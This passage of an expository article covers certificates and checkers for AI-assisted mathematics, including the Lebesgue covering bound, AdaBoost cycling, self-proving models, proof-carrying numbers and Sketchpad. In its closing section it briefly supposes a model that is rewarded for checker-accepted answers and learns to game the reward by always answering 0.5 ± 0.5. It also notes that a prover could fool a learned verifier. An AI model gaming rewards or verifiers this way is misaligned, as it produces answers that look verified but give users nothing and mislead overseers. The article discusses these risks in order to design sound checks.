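*An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* (Zeng, 2026) uses a larger certificate of this kind. In 1914 Henri Lebesgue asked for the smallest area of a convex shape that can cover every flat set of diameter at most 1. Any such cover must contain a copy of a disk, a rounded triangle and a rounded pentagon, all of width 1, and therefore also their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them. Zeng proves that this hull has an area of at least 0.834 for every placement of the three shapes, which improves on the previous lower bound of 0.832, proved in 2005.

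Once symmetries are removed, five numbers describe the placement. Hand estimates and further certificates exclude placements where the shapes are far apart, leaving a small five-dimensional box to subdivide. On each piece, the checker can prove that a particular polygon lies inside the hull and has an area of at least 0.834, so the hull's area is also at least 0.834.

The certificate has 6,747,165 records. If each took as long as a box in the QAOA check, the whole check would take about eight hours, though the geometric tests may be faster or slower. The smallest margin above 0.834 is more than 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is over 200,000 times the unit roundoff of double precision. A checker with outward rounding can therefore confirm it, provided that overestimation stays smaller than the margin.

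### AdaBoost and a cycle that never forms

The third type of certificate supports a statement about infinite time. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that combines simple rules for classifying examples. At each step it picks the rule with the best weighted score, then lowers the weights of the examples that the rule classifies correctly and raises the weights of the others. In 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether the weights always approach a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample with 2,500 examples and eight rules.

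Ordinary simulation could not have settled this, because every floating-point trajectory eventually repeats, as explained in the section on the Lorenz attractor. The project's early numerical experiments had found only cycles.

The counterexample joins two small systems, A and B. Whichever is ahead receives a burst of five updates, which multiplies its lead over a common baseline by about 0.307 for A or 0.452 for B. For the two to stay in balance, A must receive about 40.26% of the bursts in the long run. If that fraction is irrational, the sequence of bursts can never become periodic, and neither can the weights.

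Enclosures cannot prove that a number is irrational, so Wang uses algebra. If the fraction were rational, some positive power of A's factor would equal some positive power of B's. The two factors are roots of two explicit polynomials that are irreducible over the rationals. The product of all the roots is 1/2 for the first polynomial and 1 for the second. Equal powers would therefore force a positive power of 1/2 to equal 1, which is impossible.

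This argument requires knowing exactly which root each factor is. An interval around A's factor may overlap an interval around a root even if the two numbers differ. The certificate therefore proves by exact algebra that the factor is a root of the polynomial, and it also proves that the polynomial has only one root in the range spanned by both intervals.

The certificate consists of sixteen finite checks that use exact fractions and intervals with rational endpoints. One check covers the first 140 updates and proves that the chosen rule beats every alternative by more than 10⁻⁸ at each update. After that, the weights are close enough to the limiting pattern for the written proof to cover the rest.

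Wang's main script checks its requirements with assertions, which Python can be set to skip. Even an exact checker could then accept anything, so the script will not run in that mode.

The first implementation uses the algebra system SymPy. A second rechecks the main inequalities in SageMath, another algebra system, so it would expose a bug specific to SymPy. But the two programs follow the same specification and share some of the checking code. Wang points out that neither program would catch an error in the specification.

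### What each proof relies on

The table lists the parts of the trusted base that differ between the results. All the results also rely on the checker's code and on the hardware.

| Result | What AI did | Certificate | Checker | Also trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime gaps, large k | Neural search suggested a shape already known; Claude helped write and debug the software | One fraction, settings and a claimed bound | Recomputes the bound in ball arithmetic | Arb, the Fourier error bounds, the sieve theorem |
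| Fourier function | Neural search failed and prompted a new formulation; Claude helped with the software | A polynomial with rational coefficients | Exact factorisation and a Sturm chain | Exact arithmetic, the formula for the Fourier transform |
| QAOA conjecture | Claude suggested the graph and wrote the code | A tree of boxes | Confirms the tiling and every bound | mpmath, the formulas for T and K, the symmetries used |
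| AdaBoost cycling | GPT-5.4 Pro found the construction; other models criticised and simplified it | Sixteen finite statements | Exact checks in SymPy, partly repeated in SageMath | The algebra software, the argument about infinite time |
| Lebesgue's problem | Language editing, formatting and consistency checks | 6,747,165 records | Recomputes the covering and every area bound | Interval arithmetic, the reduction to five numbers |

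The last column contains a good deal of mathematics that the checkers do not examine, and AI systems helped with some of it.

### When the same model writes the proof and the checker

The first version of the QAOA proof did not refute the conjecture, even if every calculation in it was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 had written a numerical proof that K < T at one local maximum of T, but the global maximum might have been somewhere else. A second program that checked the same inequality would have given the same result. Lennart Binkowski, the physicist who wrote the article, calls that version "fundamentally flawed". He replaced it with the covering argument and reviewed all the code, which Sonnet had written.

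The same model can repeat one error in several programs. If it implements the definition of M₂ incorrectly and lets the inner integral run from 0 to 1 instead of stopping at 1 − t₂, then with F = 1, J₁ and J₂ become 1 instead of 1/3, and the quotient becomes 4. The search program, the certifier and the checker could all return 4 in exact arithmetic. Comparing the result with the hand calculation of 4/3 or with the ceiling of 1.386 would expose the error. Roeling's search uses both kinds of test, but known answers reveal only errors that affect the test cases. A ceiling reveals only errors that push the result above it, and the faulty run near k = 3600 stayed below its ceiling.

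In *Mahler measures at interior CM points*, the AI system Kimi assisted with the exploration, proof strategy, interval checks and manuscript. The author checked all of this work, but rerunning the interval calculations with other software would not reveal a wrong or incomplete list of inequalities.

A recent case from quantum physics suggests that such errors are harder to find than numerical ones. Douglas (2026), in *The I3322 quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension*, studies a limit on quantum correlations that no finite-dimensional system reaches. Douglas used several families of language models and told some sessions to try to refute the work. A first version appeared on 3 August 2026. An exact audit then showed that a numerical ingredient of the proof was wrong, and Douglas withdrew the claims the next day. Rebuilt proofs followed within days, including a new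 result on how quickly finite-dimensional systems approach the limit. One step of that result depended on an assumption Douglas had not established, and the step was not replaced until September. Lean had checked parts of the argument, but not that step.

Human review can find such gaps, but it is slow. Wang's project used 133 prompts and about 64 hours of GPT-5.4 Pro's response time over roughly two weeks, and verifying the solution then took more than a month. When asked to review the proof, the models often missed gaps and ambiguities, and Wang reports that agreement between them did not establish correctness. To make review easier, Wang published a table linking each of the sixteen checks to the lemma that uses it and the relevant code.

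A proof assistant can check those links as well. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a yes-or-no function of random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of them. The proof, which people and AI developed together, combines written estimates with interval arithmetic on boxes. Lean has verified both the written argument and the numerical certificates. If a certificate proved the wrong inequality or left out a box, the next step would not follow and Lean would reject the proof. A reader still has to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended result, but this requires checking only one short inequality instead of many intermediate ones.

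Prime-gap research now also includes proofs of this kind. Roeling notes that two other bounds from 2026, which put infinitely many pairs of primes within 212 and then 186 of each other, came with Lean certificates. He describes formal verification as the stronger guarantee. Verifying his own large-k bounds this way would require formal proofs of the reduction to a one-dimensional integral and of the error bounds for the finite sum.

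## Language models that attach an error bound to their answer

In the previous section's examples, people designed a certificate and a checker for each new theorem. That is too slow for someone who asks a language model for a number. Instead, the model would have to return a certificate with its answer, in a form that an existing checker can read. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) define and train models that do this for exact answers, and call them self-proving.

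### Self-proving models

The definition starts from a verifier, which is a checker that may also put questions to the model before deciding. A person writes the verifier for one kind of problem, and it stays fixed whatever model it faces. It has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: some prover, meaning a program that supplies proofs, can get the correct answer accepted for every input.
- Soundness: the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the input and whatever the prover does. This must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

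Neither condition depends on the model. The model is scored separately by the probability that the verifier accepts its answer and proof on inputs from a given distribution. A worse model gets more rejections, but the verifier still accepts any particular wrong answer with probability at most s. Ordinary test accuracy gives no such bound for individual answers, so a model that scores 90% on algebra problems may still be wrong on the one the user cares about.

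Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, with the certificate from the first section. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is the pair 1 and −1. No proof can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so s is zero. The team trained small transformers (6.3 million parameters) on whole numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with an accepted proof |
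|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers is the most accurate, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. With the model in the last row, the user knows that every answer the verifier accepts is correct. The verifier rejects the other 4%, although more than half of those answers are correct and only their proofs are wrong.

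The intermediate steps in the last row are the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm. The models proved answers even for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned more than copying out the algorithm. Reinforcement learning needs no example proofs, because it rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. However, the run took more than a month on one graphics processor, and the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Each model handles a single kind of problem, and Amit and colleagues leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many verifiers.

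The verifier can also be a neural network. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train verifiers on labelled examples. This suits tasks without a formal specification, such as judging whether code matches an English description. But a network that is right on average may still accept false claims that a prover has constructed to fool it. Numerical claims usually have an exact mathematical statement, so their checkers can avoid this weakness.

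### From exact answers to real numbers

No finite decimal equals π, so a verifier that accepted only exact answers would reject every decimal a model could give. Amit and colleagues also define a version for approximate answers, with a threshold on the error. The verifier must be able to accept exact answers and must reject, with high probability, any answer whose error exceeds the threshold. It may accept or reject any other answer. This definition is too weak for π if the model has to answer in decimals, because no answer would be exact and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy it.

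We can avoid the problem by making the error bound part of the answer. The model returns a number m and a radius r, and the claim is that the true value lies within r of m. This claim is either true or false, so soundness has its usual meaning. Many pairs are now correct for the same question, which the general definition also allows. But most of them are useless because r is too large, so the user also has to set a limit on r.

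### A protocol for one integral

Suppose a user asks for the integral of e^(−x²) from 0 to 1, with r at most 0.00001. The model returns 0.74683 ± 0.00001 and the certificate "eight series terms". The checker already contains the series from the first section, whose terms are (−1)ⁿ/(n!·(2n + 1)) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

1. The checker confirms that r is within the user's limit and that the certificate asks for at most 100 terms. Without a cap, a model could tie up the checker by asking for a billion terms. A hundred terms are enough for about 160 decimal places.
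2. It adds the first seven terms as exact fractions and gets 1614779/2162160.
3. It adds the eighth term, −1/75600, and gets 1009219/1351350.
4. The terms alternate in sign and shrink, so the integral lies between these two sums. Rounded outward, they are 0.7468228 and 0.7468361.
5. Both sums lie between 0.74682 and 0.74684, so the checker accepts.

The checker compares exact fractions, so no step involves rounding. For example, 1614779/2162160 is less than 0.74684 because 1614779 × 100000 is less than 74684 × 2162160. The decimals in step 4 are only for the reader.

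The same checker would treat other replies as follows:

| Reply | Interval from the series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74683 ± 0.00001, seven terms | [0.7467291, 0.7468361] | Not proved |
| 0.74638 ± 0.00001, eight terms | [0.7468228, 0.7468361] | Proved false |
| 0.5 ± 0.5, two terms | [0.6666666, 1] | True, but r exceeds the limit |

The first reply makes a true claim, but seven terms are too few to prove it, so the model could try again with more. In the second, the model swapped two digits. The series interval does not overlap the claimed one, so adding terms would not help. The third requires no calculation, because e^(−x²) lies between 0 and 1 throughout the range.

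A more flexible checker might let the model supply the series, but it could then accept a correct bound for the wrong integral. Suppose the model mistakenly uses e^(−x) instead of e^(−x²) and returns 0.63213 ± 0.00002, with the terms 1, −1/2, 1/6, −1/24 and so on. These terms also alternate and shrink, and eight of them correctly place the sum between 0.6321180 and 0.6321429. To reject this answer, a sound checker must derive the series from the user's integral or require a proof that the series equals that integral.

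If the model chooses the formula to integrate, the checker cannot verify that it is the one the user meant. For example, the area under "the bell curve" from 0 to 1 is about 0.7468 for e^(−x²) but about 0.3413 for the standard normal distribution. A sensible interface would display the formula next to the answer.

A user could add the eight fractions by hand, but people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to human verifiers who sometimes make mistakes when checking. More checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. For example, if a person gets each of ten checks right 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, even if the model answers every question well. The paper's simulations used language models in place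 of people, so they do not show how often people make such mistakes.

In this example the model contributes very little. The checker adds the same terms a solver would, and it could find the number eight itself by trying one, two, three and so on. Amit and colleagues point out that a verifier should do less work than an honest prover, since otherwise it could do the computation itself. Their own verifier meets this requirement because its two multiplications, one addition and two divisions take less work than Euclid's algorithm. For a standard integral, the user might as well run validated software instead of asking a model.

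### Three divisions of labour

There are three main ways to divide the work between a language model and a program that the user trusts.

| Approach | What the model does | What the program does | What the user must trust, besides the problem statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified software | Chooses a program and its inputs | Computes the answer and the error bound | The whole program |
| Hints | Proposes an answer and a certificate | Replays the certificate | The checker and the lemmas behind it |
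| Full proof | Proposes an answer and proves the bound | Checks every step | The proof assistant |

BootLoops, the toolkit that Schwartz used for Muller's recurrence, mainly follows the first approach. Claude plans each calculation, runs the programs, and writes a new routine when none fits. The programs compute every number, and "at no step is the model asked for a digit". This rules out invented digits, but Claude still decides what to compute. If it chooses the wrong quantity, a correct ball around that quantity is no better than the certificate for the wrong integral.

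Schwartz's main results are closed formulas for thirty Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict the outcomes of particle collisions. Fifteen were already known and agree with the published formulas. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. Each formula had to match a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find the formula. The two calculations use different methods, so their agreement is strong evidence, but Schwartz says it is not a proof. A mistake in setting up the integral could affect both calculations, so the toolkit also checks each family of integrals against its diagram before starting.

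Another result is a proof that one kind of formula does not exist. In 1939 G. N. Watson evaluated an integral that describes a random walk on a cubic lattice, for a walker that moves equally often along all three axes. Mathematicians had since looked for a similar formula, a product of two complete elliptic integrals, that covers unequal rates. Any such product satisfies a differential equation of order 4. Schwartz reports that the simplest equation for the general integral has order 5 and cannot be split into simpler ones, which rules out such a formula. The identity behind the order-5 equation works like a certificate, because anyone can confirm it by differentiation without using the language model.

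The other applications include evolutionary trees, clinical trials, Medicare's star ratings and the US limit on ozone. For most of them, Schwartz describes the method and leaves the results to companion papers. The ozone regulation drops digits at several steps, so whether a site near the limit complies can depend on a single final digit. Exact arithmetic can replay the official calculation, but the paper does not report the results.

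AI wrote the whole package except for the modified copies of public programs. The code for the Feynman integrals alone includes about a hundred new programs. Schwartz warns that a bug could make an exhaustive search silently skip cases, and recommends hiding known targets in the search to see whether the program finds them. As with the matrix kernels, passing such tests does not prove the program correct. A user who cannot audit the code therefore relies on a lot of AI-written software.

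Access to reliable software does not ensure that a model uses it well. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) tested fifteen AI systems on 133 research problems, with and without the algebra system SageMath. Every system did better with it, by 9.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the best result, solving 67.7% of the problems without SageMath and 75.2% with it. Kimi 2.7 called the tools 1,421 times but gained only 1.5 points, because it often used them incorrectly. Snopov and Magai graded the answers against known results, which a user with a new problem would not have.

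Hints are most useful when a certificate is hard to find but easy to check, as with the approximate inverse of a matrix or Flyspeck's trees of boxes. BootLoops also uses hints for the matrix in its Krawczyk test. The limitation is that somebody has to design a sound checker for each kind of problem.

A proof assistant removes this limitation because it can check a proof of any claim its language can express. Amit and colleagues regard models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models for one verifier. For the integral, such a model would have to prove that the series equals the integral and that the partial sums enclose it, and then do the arithmetic, which is a lot of work for five digits. With LeanCert, the model can instead supply a hint and apply a theorem that people have already proved about the checker. This combines hints with a full proof and is probably the most practical way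 to put a bound on a standard function into Lean.

### Numbers quoted from a source

Many numbers in a chatbot's answers come from a table, not a calculation. Solatorio (2025) proposes a check for these in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. The model attaches to each number the identifier of an entry in a trusted database. The program that displays the answer looks up the entry, compares the values, and adds a "verified" mark if they match under a stated rule. The model cannot fake the mark by writing "verified", because the display program ignores such text.

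For example, the World Bank puts economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 at 5.7%. A model that writes 5.7% gets the mark only if it also gives the right identifier. If the rule allows rounding to the nearest whole number, 6% also passes. Solatorio's version of this rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so 6.4% would pass too. This is the same kind of problem as an error bound that is too wide, and a stricter rule that rounds only the source's number would fix it.

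Despite its name, PCN does not prove anything about a calculation. Solatorio states that PCN guarantees neither the model's reasoning nor the truth of the source. If the database contained the slightly wrong value of Rump's expression from Rump's own survey, PCN would mark it as verified. It would also accept the 5.7% in a sentence about the wrong year, since it compares only the numbers. A user could notice the wrong year by checking the source details shown with the mark. If the model adds two quoted figures, the total usually has no entry in the database and gets no mark. Checking numbers of this kind requires an error certificate.

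### Certifying the model itself

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) instead certifies a model once for all its answers. It teaches a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic on a grid, as people do on paper. An ordinary program shows the model an image of three cells, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves to the next cells. The model's output depends only on the current image because it receives no other input.

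This makes an exhaustive test possible. For addition, a view consists of two cells with eleven possible contents each (a digit or a blank) and a carry that is present or absent, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 views. All the procedures together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446. If the model is right on every view and the surrounding program is correct, the model is right for numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean and also showed that no finite test would be enough if the model could see its earlier steps, as it does when it reasons in text.

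Like the neural network certificates discussed earlier, the test has to allow for rounding. For each view, the model scores every possible output and picks the one with the highest score. The smallest lead of a correct output was 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry. Rounding could lower the correct score and raise a rival's, so the certificate holds if every score changes by less than half that lead, or 1.51. Processing several views at once changed the scores by at most 1.09. But compressing an earlier version of the model to 4 bits per weight turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. Mohsenvand therefore ran the test, which took 3.5 minutes, on the laptop and in the number format that the model would use. On a different graphics processor, the software rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest leads unless the user asks for the full test.

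Mohsenvand also compared Sketchpad with ten language models on 220 problems, consisting of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits.

| System | Correct answers (of 220) |
|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B without Sketchpad | 23 |

The difference between 220 and 217 means little by itself, since a system with a 1% error rate would get all 220 right about 11% of the time. It matters more that GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones. Sketchpad's guarantee depends on the 2,446 views, not on this comparison. It also depends on the surrounding program, which has a few hundred lines per procedure and no formal proof. An ordinary arithmetic library would also solve all 220 problems exactly, so the result is interesting because a neural network does the work.

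Sketchpad doesn't attach a certificate to each answer, so someone who receives only the number has to trust that the certified model produced it. For some problems, though, they can check the number itself, for example by squaring one of Sketchpad's square roots, as in the first section.

### Testing models on error bounds

Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, asked four language models to rewrite 2,037 expressions so that floating-point arithmetic would evaluate them more accurately. The models improved 67.2% of the expressions, while Herbie, a conventional tool for this task, improved 93.7%. But the models improved 79 of the 129 expressions on which Herbie failed. In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2), which avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers. This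 reduced the average error from 4.5 to 2.6 bits, whereas Herbie's version raised it to 15.3.

Using these rewrites unchecked would be risky, because in more than 46% of cases the new expression was not equivalent to the original. The models did especially badly when an expression contained constants with many digits, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models are poor at judging the size of numerical errors. If so, a bound that a model simply states deserves little trust. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy at sampled inputs by comparing each result with a 256-bit calculation. To certify a rewrite, a checker would have to prove the two expressions equal and bound the rounding error over the whole range of inputs.

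Amit and colleagues trained models to prove exact whole-number answers, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models can reduce rounding error. Neither experiment measures how often a language model can return a real number with an error bound that a checker accepts.

Such an experiment could follow the integral protocol, since a program can grade every reply. If the model were rewarded for every answer the checker accepted, it could learn to answer 0.5 ± 0.5 every time, so only intervals narrower than a set limit should earn a reward. Under a strict limit, an untrained model might have no successes to learn from, so training could start with a generous limit and tighten it gradually.

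In a test on standard integrals, even a perfect model would only match existing validated software. A more informative test would use problems whose certificates are hard to find, such as nonlinear systems that need a good starting point or inequalities that need a clever subdivision. It should compare the model with a conventional search program given the same computing time, and count only the bounds that the checker accepts.
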